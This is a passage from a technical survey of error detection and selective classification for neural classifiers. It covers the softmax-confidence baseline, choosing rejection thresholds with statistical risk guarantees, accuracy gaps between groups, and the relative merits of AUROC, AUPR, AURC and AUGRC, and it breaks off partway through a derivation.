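The order of the MSPs is still informative. The digit classifier's MSPs were usually even higher on real test digits than on noise, so they separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 would let most of the noise through, but a threshold close to 1 could catch much of it.

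In an appendix, Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for a confidence value that a user could interpret directly. MSP is poorly suited to this because with two classes it can't fall below 50%, however strange the input. They replaced it with the logistic function of the largest logit z, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which can take any value between 0 and 1. To evaluate these values, they computed 2c − 1 for each prediction with confidence c, reversed the sign if the prediction was wrong, and averaged the results. The median score over five training runs was 97% on MNIST, 88% on CIFAR-10, 74% on tweets and 67% on film reviews.

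The new confidence value scored about as well as a constant confidence of 1 on three of the tasks and worse on the fourth. A constant confidence of 1 scores 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, which gives 97%, 89%, 73% and 73% for these networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel anticipated this problem and added a second measure, a "soft" F1 score. It combines precision and recall for errors and counts 1 − c as a partial rejection, so a constant confidence of 1 gets no credit. The four results on this measure were between 24% and 29%, which they took to mean that there was much room for improvement.

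### Unfamiliar inputs

For the second problem, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed the usual test inputs with inputs from another source and measured how often a usual input had a higher MSP than one from the other source. The CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against noise. The digit classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.85 against printed letters to 0.99 against one kind of noise, and the film review classifier reached 0.95 against product reviews. The weak results were for inputs that resembled the training data. When they left five of the 20 newsgroup subjects out of training, the AUROC for recognising posts on those subjects was 0.75. The newswire tagger had an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, where its MSP averaged 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the 0.61 to the weblogs' similarity in style to newswire.

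### The abnormality module

To show that a detector using other information could outperform MSP, Hendrycks and Gimpel built one called an abnormality module. They first trained a classifier together with a decoder, extra layers that reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal activity. They then froze both and added a scorer that uses the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, since a poor reconstruction can indicate that an input is unlike the training data. They trained the scorer on clean training examples and noisy copies of them to output a score between 0 and 1 indicating whether an input was normal.

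They tested the module on TIMIT, a speech dataset, with a network that identifies the speech sound in the middle of a short audio clip. The scorer's training examples contained artificial hiss and rumble. The test recordings instead had background sounds from places such as airports, cars and restaurants, and one test set consisted of Chinese speech. Averaged over the nine kinds of unfamiliar audio, AUROC rose from 0.80 with MSP to 0.97 with the module. For restaurant noise, it rose from 0.68 to 0.95. On handwritten digits, the average over five kinds of unfamiliar images rose from 0.93 to a rounded 1.00.

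This gain was in detecting unfamiliar inputs, not errors. The background noise barely changed the speech network's error rate, which was 29.7% on the ordinary test recordings and 30.4% on the distorted ones. Since the predictions were almost as reliable as before, there was little reason to expect MSP to fall. A system that rejected every recording the module flagged as abnormal would have discarded about 70 correct predictions for every 30 errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that users may want to know that an input is unfamiliar even if it does little to reduce the network's accuracy. But they did not test whether the module ranks errors better than MSP does.

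Another speech experiment in the paper supports the idea that MSP responds to noise mainly when the noise disrupts the classification. A recurrent network, which processes a recording in sequence, transcribed speech with the same kinds of background noise, and its transcription errors more than doubled. MSP separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 0.98 or more. Because this network outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments, Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the blank's logit before applying softmax. The two speech networks differed in design, so the comparison isn't controlled. They did not report error detection for the transcriptions, since these are seldom simply right or wrong.

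The training method also proved hard to extend. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tried to teach image classifiers to recognise unfamiliar inputs by training them on noise-distorted images. The classifiers quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of unfamiliar images no better than before. Training on large, varied collections of real images worked much better.

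### Weaknesses of the design

The test sets were small by today's standards, with 10,000 images for each of the three image tasks, but sampling error is a minor concern for most of the error detection results. The CIFAR-10 network made about 500 errors, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.008 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The six-subject Reuters result is less certain. The full Reuters collection has nearly 8,000 stories, including those used for training. A test set of 2,000 would contain only about 50 errors, giving a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.83 to 0.95.

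A larger weakness is that each error detection result comes from one trained network, so the table can't show how much the AUROC would change with another training run or another design. The digit experiments hint at how much it might change. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a second classifier with the same depth and width as the first but added a decoder, and its MSP separated digits from black-and-white photographs with an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.95.

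The results for unfamiliar inputs also depended heavily on which inputs Hendrycks and Gimpel chose. With scene images and noise combined, the AUROC was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for CIFAR-100. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged ten runs on a wider range of unfamiliar images and obtained 0.89 and 0.73.

In a later study, some text classifiers did far worse than those tested in 2016. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of classifier, including some that average word vectors, on short film reviews and tested whether MSP was lower on other text. The older designs were often near chance or below it. With these, a threshold that caught 95% of newsgroup posts would also have rejected almost every film review. Transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text always beat chance.

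Hendrycks and Gimpel did not examine the consequences of errors. They chose no thresholds and reported neither coverage nor selective risk, so their results don't show how many errors would remain after rejecting a given number of predictions.

In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel graded AUROC values: excellent from 0.9 to 1, good from 0.8, fair from 0.7, poor from 0.6 and fail from 0.5. They called these grades debatable and imprecise, with good reason. Error detection on CIFAR-10 counts as excellent with an AUROC of 0.93, although its AUPR implies that most rejections are false alarms. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, warn that cut-offs at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 may tempt medical researchers to reanalyse their data until the result counts as "good".

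### Advice to later researchers

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted others to beat their baseline and suggested ways to do so. A detector might flag an input as unfamiliar if it lies unusually far from other examples of its predicted class, or a second network might learn to recognise abnormal activity across the classifier's layers. They also proposed that detectors give the probability that a prediction is correct, instead of only sorting predictions into right and wrong.

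Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended testing new methods on several kinds of data and network, because success on images may not carry over to text. They suggested MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB reviews and tweets as a basic set. They also advised reporting AUROC, AUPR and the classifier's accuracy together. Accuracy matters because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for errors, since every rejected prediction is an error.

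Hendrycks and Gimpel also advised against treating the 2016 figures as records to beat, since networks would keep changing. They recommended that researchers compute MSP on their own classifier and compare any new score with it on the same predictions. This keeps improvements in the classifier from being mistaken for improvements in the score. MSP is still used as a baseline. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call it the standard failure predictor and propose a way to catch errors it misses. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes it as a baseline that more elaborate scores rarely beat at detecting errors.

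## Choosing a threshold and checking the errors it leaves

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a user can't choose one from it alone. Two hospitals with the same classifier and ROC curve may need different thresholds, for instance because one has more doctors to review rejected scans. The method for finding a threshold depends on what the user can specify.

| What the user specifies | Threshold | Data needed |
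|---|---|---|
| Cost of a rejection relative to an error | Chow's 1 − d, or the threshold with the lowest total cost | Calibrated probabilities, or labelled inputs |
| Share of inputs that reviewers can handle | A quantile of the MSPs | Unlabelled inputs |
| Highest acceptable error rate | The lowest threshold whose upper limit on selective risk meets the target | Labelled inputs |

In all three cases, the data should be a validation set, meaning inputs reserved for setting the threshold.

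### Costs

If a rejection is d times as bad as an error, Chow's rule puts the threshold at 1 − d. This is valid for MSP only if the probabilities are calibrated, at least near the threshold. If d = 0.1, for example, about 10% of predictions with an MSP near 0.9 must be wrong. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network had a mean MSP of 0.981 on 1,000 held-out photographs but an accuracy of 92.4%, so it made about four times as many errors as its probabilities implied. A threshold of 0.9 would probably be too low for this network.

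A user who knows d can avoid this problem by adding up the losses at several thresholds on labelled inputs. The counts below come from Gogulapati's 10,000 test photographs and are only an illustration, since a real system should use its validation set. Each error adds a loss of 1.

| Coverage | Rejections | Errors kept | Total cost, d = 0.1 | Total cost, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 708 | 708 | 708 |
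| 90% | 1,000 | 283 | 383 | 583 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 98 | 298 | 698 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 43 | 343 | 943 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 508 | 1,508 |

With d = 0.1, 80% coverage gives the lowest total penalty of the five coverage levels. Lowering coverage from 90% to 80% adds 100 in rejection penalties and removes 185 errors. Lowering it further to 70% adds another 100 but removes only 55 errors. With d = 0.3, 90% coverage is the best of the five.

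However, it is often hard to quantify how bad each kind of mistake is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear how to weigh a needless handover against a missed one.

### A coverage budget

Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs that arrive each day. The user collects the MSPs of recent inputs and sets the threshold at their 10th percentile, so that 10% of them fall below it. The actual coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90% if the user collects 1,000 MSPs, and within 0.6 points with 10,000.

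Ties can make the intended coverage unreachable, because a threshold keeps or rejects tied predictions together. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) reports this problem with a confidence score for values that a language model had extracted from receipts. A skipped processing step set one of the score's inputs to zero for every value, which left 257 distinct scores instead of 1,702. Two groups of tied values near the top of the ranking had 221 and 183 members. MSPs that round to exactly 1 can cause the same problem.

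A coverage budget limits the reviewers' work but not the errors. If the inputs become harder, the same coverage lets more errors through.

### A maximum error rate

If a threshold is the lowest at which the kept validation predictions meet a maximum error rate, the error rate among kept predictions on new data will often exceed that maximum. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated systems with overall error rates of 10%, 30% and 50% and set thresholds this way on 200 labelled predictions. With a target of 5%, the error rate among kept predictions on new data exceeded the target in 49%, 73% and 70% of trials.

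The error rate observed at a threshold can easily fall below the true rate by chance, and choosing among many thresholds favours those where it has. Better calibrated probabilities don't remove this problem. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the calibration of a score and the risk of a threshold chosen from limited data as separate statistical questions.

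The remedy is to compare the target with an upper limit on selective risk instead of the observed rate. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance keeps 300 labelled predictions and all 300 are correct. If the true error rate among such predictions were b, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the true error rate were above 1%, a sample of 300 kept predictions would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit for an error-free sample is about 1%. The limit rises to 1.6% with one error and 2.6% with three. Low targets therefore need many labels. Even with no errors, a 95% upper limit of 5% requires 59 kept predictions, a limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

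For k errors among m kept predictions, the upper limit is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j predictions out of m. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true rate is b, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low, for example 0.05. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit. It requires independent predictions but assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores.

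### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv built this bound into an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score such as MSP, n labelled inputs, a target error rate and δ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled inputs by MSP.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list, which keeps about half of the inputs.
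3. Count the errors among the kept predictions and compute the upper limit, using δ / ⌈log₂ n⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the limit is below the target, move the threshold halfway towards the lowest one still in play. Otherwise, move it halfway towards the highest.
5. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, return the last threshold together with its upper limit.

This example uses 1,000 labelled inputs with invented error counts, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05. The ten rounds share δ equally, so each uses 0.005.

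| Round | Kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.5% | Lower the threshold |
| 2 | 750 | 6 | 0.8% | 2.1% | Lower the threshold |
| 3 | 875 | 25 | 2.9% | 4.6% | Lower the threshold |
| 4 | 937 | 45 | 4.8% | 6.9% | Raise the threshold |

In round 4, the observed rate meets the target but the upper limit doesn't. The next round keeps 906 inputs. The user should check the returned limit, since the last threshold tested may have failed.

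Dividing δ in step 3 corrects for searching. Each limit has some chance of being too low, and with ten limits, the chance that at least one is too low can be up to ten times as large. Using a tenth of δ for each limit keeps the total chance at or below δ. This reasoning holds if the thresholds are fixed in advance, but here the labels determine which threshold comes next. Zhou and Wang use a stricter correction, dividing δ by the number of all candidate thresholds. In round 3 of the example, this would raise the limit from 4.6% to 5.7%, so the threshold would fail.

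Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, using about 25,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and about 25,000 others to check it. They set a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001. When a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five, ResNet-50 kept 59% of the test photographs with an error rate of 1.9%, and the older VGG-16 kept 54% with an error rate of 1.8%. When only the top class counted, ResNet-50 kept 26% and VGG-16 kept 23%.

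The published guarantee looks too strong. ResNet-50's threshold kept about 14,850 of the photographs used to set it, and the model misclassified about 269 of them (1.81%). With δ = 0.001 divided by 15 rounds, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the error rate, but the paper reports 2.00%. The test results suggest the true error rate was close to 2%, but a threshold with the promised 99.9% confidence would have kept fewer photographs.

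In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied the algorithm to a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The error rates on held-out data stayed below every target they tried. But the system's first choice was wrong for about 87% of spectra, so the algorithm could keep only a small fraction of them.

### Newer guarantees

A user can simplify the correction by fixing a short list of thresholds before looking at any validation labels. Gogulapati took 21 candidates from the scores of a separate set of 1,000 photographs. The 21 candidates, five scores and three validation set sizes gave 315 combinations, so each limit used 0.05 / 315. With a target of 5%, the MSP threshold kept 71%, 80% and 85% of test photographs for validation sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 photographs, respectively.

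With 1,000 validation photographs, the chosen threshold kept 845, of which 15 were errors. The upper limit on the error rate was 4.0%, and the error rate on the test photographs was 2.1%. The margin is this large because the limit has to cover 315 combinations at once, and it reduces coverage. These results come from one network on one dataset.

Another option is to test thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, for example from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole of δ. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compares the two approaches on answers from language models. At the main target, dividing δ equally approved no rule in any of 300 trials, while two fixed orders did slightly better, approving one in 23 and 22 trials.

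Some recent methods give the weaker guarantee that the error rate meets the target on average over possible validation sets. *LEC* (2025) derives a threshold with this property. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) studies choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on validation data. With this choice, the average error rate can exceed the target by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one example is removed, which should be small if the score ranks predictions well. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds another threshold that determines how many classes the system lists for each kept input.

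A user who sets a threshold only once may exceed the target error rate, even if the method guarantees that rate on average. Gurram used a method of this kind on the receipts with a target of 10%. The error rate averaged 9.6% over 40 random splits of the data, but it exceeded the target in 47.5% of them.

### Separate data

The upper limit is only valid if the validation predictions resemble those the classifier makes in use. Predictions on training inputs don't, because the network makes unusually few errors on them, so a threshold set there would be too low. The test set must also be kept separate from the data used to choose the threshold. If a user tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck, and no unused data will remain to check it.

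Any score that learns from labels needs separate labelled data for setting its threshold. Gurram fitted a flexible score and its threshold on the same receipts, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate on new receipts averaged 12.7% and exceeded the target in 95% of splits. Fitting the score on one half of the receipts and setting the threshold on the other lowered the average to 9.2%. MSP has nothing to fit after the classifier is trained, so it is easier to use safely with few labels.

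Related inputs should be kept on the same side of any split. Values from one receipt tend to be right or wrong together, and Gurram estimates that this roughly halves the effective size of the validation set. A limit computed as if all the values were independent is therefore too low. The same would be true of several scans of one patient or several frames of one video.

### Differences between groups

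A limit on selective risk applies to all kept predictions together, so the error rate in some groups can exceed it. For example, selective risk is 2% when the error rate is 21% in a group that makes up 5% of kept predictions and 1% in the rest. Zhou and Wang found such differences in a detector of AI-generated images. At a threshold meant to keep errors below 20%, the error rate was at most 2% for images from two generators but 23% to 30% for images from two others.

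Rejecting low-confidence predictions can also widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies a class. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, for example, blond hair is correlated with being female, so a network can use gender to predict hair colour. They divided each dataset into groups by class and cue, trained networks without the group labels, and measured each group's accuracy as they raised the MSP threshold and coverage fell.

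Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy gained little accuracy or lost some. The MultiNLI task is to judge how one sentence relates to another. Lowering overall coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, the worst group, typically blond men, became less accurate as the threshold rose. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

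Results on the other three datasets were mixed. One consisted of chest X-rays, where a network trained to detect fluid around the lung can learn to detect chest drains instead. Such a network is most likely to miss patients with fluid but no drain, who may not yet have had any treatment. Rejection did not reliably improve accuracy for these patients.

Jones and colleagues also compared MSP with a method that kept the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but chose them at random, regardless of group. The worst group had higher accuracy under random selection than under MSP, so the groups' different starting accuracies don't fully explain the widening gap.

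This happens because the worst groups contain many confident errors. A prediction's margin is its confidence on the log-odds scale, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Rejection removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. If the margins in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and −0.5, the groups have accuracies of 84% and 31% without rejection. Rejecting every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1 changes these to 96% and 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a common class of symmetric distributions, rejecting more predictions steadily raises accuracy that starts above 50% and steadily lowers accuracy that starts below it.

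They tested group distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy, which trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. The resulting networks had more similar accuracies across groups, and rejection then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. Small gaps remained on two of them. The method needs group labels for the training data, which many users don't have.

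Later work supports the warning. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, finds that rejection lowers error rates without reducing the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that rejection affects groups unequally because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, whose members may then face more delays as well as more errors. When a small group has too little data, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain it instead of rejecting its members.

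A separate threshold for each group is a more direct remedy, but it reduces coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that setting a threshold for each difficulty level cut violations of the risk target from 9–11% to zero on a question-answering test, while the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Each group also needs its own labels. To show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 1% in all ten groups of a population, a user would need at least 528 kept predictions per group, even if none were wrong.

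### Records to keep in use

All these limits depend on new inputs coming from the same source as the validation set, so the user has to keep checking after the system is deployed. Coverage is the easiest figure to track because it requires no labels. If it changes suddenly, the MSPs have shifted and the user should investigate. However, the error rate can change even when coverage stays steady.

Errors among kept predictions are harder to count because reviewers normally see only the rejected inputs. The user therefore needs to have people label a random sample of kept predictions, preferably without seeing the classifier's answers. Gurram had three people check a sample of accepted receipt values this way and found an error rate of 1.3%, well within the 10% target. If an audit of 300 kept predictions finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1% for the period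 the audit covers.

Repeated audits have the same problem as searching for a threshold, because someone who computes a new upper limit on selective risk every week will eventually get one that is too low. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) measures coverage and selective risk in successive time windows, using labels for randomly chosen inputs. Within each window, its upper limit on risk remains valid however often the user checks it.

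If coverage falls from 85% to 80%, reviewers have a third more rejected inputs to check. Useful records include the number of rejected inputs, how long they wait for review and the share the classifier got wrong. Gogulapati's threshold for the 5% target rejected 1,520 test photographs, of which the network had misclassified 533, so reviewers would have confirmed its answer about two times out of three. Reviewers who see mostly correct predictions may start to approve them without looking closely. A second person should therefore label some of the rejected inputs independently, to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

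## Comparing systems: what AUROC leaves out

The two rates on an ROC curve don't depend on how common errors are, but the consequences of a threshold do. Suppose a threshold rejects 80% of a classifier's errors and 20% of its correct predictions. The table shows what this means for 10,000 inputs at two error rates.

| | 500 errors | 2,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 400 | 1,600 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 1,900 | 1,600 |
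| Precision | 17% | 50% |
| Coverage | 77% | 68% |
| Errors kept | 100 | 400 |
| Selective risk | 1.3% | 5.9% |

The two cases share the same point on the ROC curve, but reviewers find an error in about one of every six rejected inputs in the first case and one of every two in the second. Selective risk is also more than four times as high in the second case.

An ROC point determines only the factors by which the odds of an error change. Here, rejected predictions have 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times the original odds, and kept predictions have 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 of them. With 500 errors, the original odds are 500 to 9,500, or 0.053. Kept predictions therefore have odds of 0.013, or a selective risk of 1.3%. A user can apply the same factors to another error rate if the MSPs of errors and of correct predictions keep the same distributions. That assumption is doubtful when harder inputs cause a higher error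 rate.

### The dispute over AUPR

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a popular alternative to AUROC because precision, unlike AUROC, reflects the error rate. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the usual reason for using it, that AUROC can be close to 100% and a badly ranked error then barely lowers it.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general claim that AUPR is the better measure for comparing models when positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

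Their main argument is that rarity is not what separates the two measures. With errors as the positive class, their result reads:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR

AUPR = 1 − (share of correct predictions) × mean of (FPR / share of all predictions rejected)

FPR is the false positive rate, and both means are over the thresholds at which the system rejects one more error. In the example with ten predictions, the three errors have MSPs of 0.41, 0.70 and 0.91. As the threshold passes each one, the FPR is 0, 2/7 and 4/7, and the share rejected is 1/10, 4/10 and 7/10. The formulas give the same AUROC of 0.714 and AUPR of 0.643 calculated earlier.

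Because precision divides by the share of predictions rejected, false alarms count most in AUPR at low thresholds, where the system has rejected little. Suppose a better score swapped the error at 0.70 with the correct prediction at 0.62. AUROC would rise by 0.048 and AUPR by 0.056. If the score instead swapped the error at 0.91 with the correct prediction at 0.88, AUROC would again rise by 0.048, but AUPR would rise by only 0.024, even though a threshold is more likely to miss the more confident error.

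McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when missed positives do serious harm or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They recommend AUPR when false positives are the more serious mistake, as in choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A team that can check only a few predictions, and wants most of those to be errors, is in a similar position.

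They also warn that AUPR can favour groups with more positives. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Picking by AUPR lowered AUROC in the group with fewer positives, while picking by AUROC raised it in both. The effect was mild on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates. None of these experiments concerned error detection. In that setting, the favoured group would be the one with the most errors, which may be less objectionable.

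Precision can still be reported for a single classifier, but AUPR is also hard to compare between classifiers because it rises with the error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that differences in AUPR between models on the same dataset are typically similar to those in classification performance, so it is hard to tell whether a higher AUPR reflects better detection or more errors. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) describes AUPR as comparable only between models of similar accuracy.

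### Each classifier has its own errors

AUROC also can't show which of two classifiers is better at avoiding undetected errors. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, point out that different models misclassify different inputs. Each model's AUROC therefore comes from a different detection problem, even when the test images are the same.

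A classifier's AUROC can rise when it makes more mistakes. Suppose the classifier in the example also got the prediction with an MSP of 0.55 wrong, and every MSP stayed the same. Accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. With four errors and six correct predictions, MSP would order 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, so AUROC would rise from 0.714 to 0.833. The new error is easy to detect because its MSP is low.

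Galil and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ding and others took a classifier's recorded predictions and turned the least confident correct ones into errors. The more they turned, the higher AUROC rose. Galil and colleagues reply that AUROC doesn't simply reward low accuracy. The example supports them, because AUROC would fall to 0.5 if the extra error were the prediction at 0.99 instead. Whether AUROC rises or falls depends on which predictions go wrong, so a reader who sees only two AUROCs can't tell whether the higher one reflects better ranking or errors that are easier to detect.

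The problem also affects comparisons of confidence scores. Jaeger and colleagues observe that many methods for improving these scores change how the classifier is trained or how it predicts. The classifier then makes different errors under each method, so each score is tested on a different set of errors. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is different, as Ashukha and colleagues note, because whether an input counts as unfamiliar does not depend on the model.

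Jaeger and colleagues found a clear case in ConfidNet, an additional network that estimates the softmax probability of the true class. Its developers had reported a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Monte Carlo dropout runs a classifier many times with random parts switched off, averages the softmax outputs and takes the MSP of the average. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced the result, with AUROCs on CIFAR-100 of 0.889 for ConfidNet and 0.875 for Monte Carlo dropout.

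The ConfidNet system's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 75.5% for the other system, so it made about 200 more errors on the 9,000 test photographs. Although it detected its errors better, it had more to detect, and neither AUROC nor accuracy shows which system leaves fewer errors undetected.

### The risk-coverage curve and its area

The risk-coverage curve shows both effects by plotting selective risk against coverage. At full coverage it gives the classifier's overall error rate, and its shape at lower coverage depends on the ranking. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarised it by the area under the curve, AURC:

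AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Rₖ is the selective risk when the system keeps only the k most confident of n predictions, and lower values are better. In the example, the ten values of Rₖ are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10, and their mean, the AURC, is 0.167.

Two reference points help to interpret this number. A random order has the same expected selective risk at every coverage, so its AURC is the overall error rate, here 0.3. Jürgens and colleagues use this as the baseline for their relative AURC. A perfect order keeps all seven correct predictions before any error, which gives an AURC of 0.065. For a large test set with error rate e, Geifman and colleagues approximate this minimum by

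AURC* = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

The CIFAR-100 network had an error rate of about 29%, so its AURC could not go below about 0.048. Rejecting the half of the images with the lowest MSP reduced the error rate on the rest to about 6%.

Excess AURC is the difference between AURC and this minimum, 0.103 in the example. Geifman and colleagues introduced it to allow comparisons between problems with different error rates, but it only partly achieves this. Galil and colleagues consider two classifiers that give every prediction the same confidence, one with an accuracy of 80% and the other with 20%. Neither classifier's confidence separates errors from correct predictions, but excess AURC is 0.18 for the first and 0.32 for the second.

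Normalised AURC, from Cattelan and Silva, divides the excess by the largest value it would have under random ordering:

(AURC − AURC*) / (e − AURC*)

This measure is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, regardless of accuracy. The example scores 0.44, and both constant-confidence classifiers score 1.

Software can distort all these areas when scores tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that one public implementation placed tied predictions in an arbitrary order, and that another let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve. Gogulapati avoids the arbitrary ordering by using the expected risk over all orders of the tied predictions.

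Monte Carlo dropout did better than ConfidNet on AURC, scoring 0.0670 against 0.0727, so ConfidNet had the higher average selective risk despite its higher AUROC. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for error detection.

### The weight of confident errors

Two years later, several of the same researchers argued against AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that a few confident errors can dominate it. An error at position t in the confidence ranking, counted from the most confident prediction, enters the selective risk at every coverage from t upwards. Its total contribution to AURC is

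(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n).

In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), the weight for a large population is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. This weight grows without limit as G approaches 1. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the same weights in another notation.

The table gives the weights, before division by n, for a test set of 1,000 predictions. The last column is for AUGRC, the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose.

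| Position in the ranking | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

When 1,000 predictions are ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds almost eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of predictions kept, so a single error raises it most when few predictions are kept. If a system keeps ten of the 1,000 predictions and one is wrong, its selective risk is 10%, and AURC weights this 1% coverage the same as any other level.

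AURC can improve while both accuracy and AUROC get worse. Traub and colleagues first construct such a case with 20 predictions, then show a real one on CIFAR-10. The second case compares Deep Gamblers, which trains a classifier with an extra output for abstaining, with the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout's averaged probabilities. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk curve.

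The most confident errors were on photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. If the label is wrong, the classifier's "error" may be a correct answer, and a few such cases can determine which system has the better AURC. It is therefore worth inspecting the most confident errors before trusting the AURC.

AURC's weighting suits some uses. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC as a main measure because its method is designed for low coverage, where confident errors matter most. The choice made little difference in that paper, since the rankings by excess AURC and AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91.

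### Deriving AUGRC

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk, rather than selective risk, against coverage. Generalised risk is the number of undetected errors divided by the total number of inputs, including rejected ones, which equals selective risk times coverage. If a system keeps ten of 1,000 predictions and one of the ten is wrong, its selective risk is 10% but its generalised risk is 0.1%.

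The area has a simple formula, which follows from a thought experiment with two random predictions from a large test set without ties. Use the MSP of the first as the threshold, which makes every coverage equally likely. AUGRC is then the probability that the second prediction is wrong and has an MSP above the threshold. This can happen in two ways:

1. Both predictions are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², where acc is the accuracy. The second has the higher MSP half the time, so this case contributes (1 − acc)² / 2.
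2. The first is correct and the second is wrong, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The error has the higher MSP with probability 1 − AUROC, so this case contributes (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc).

Adding the two gives

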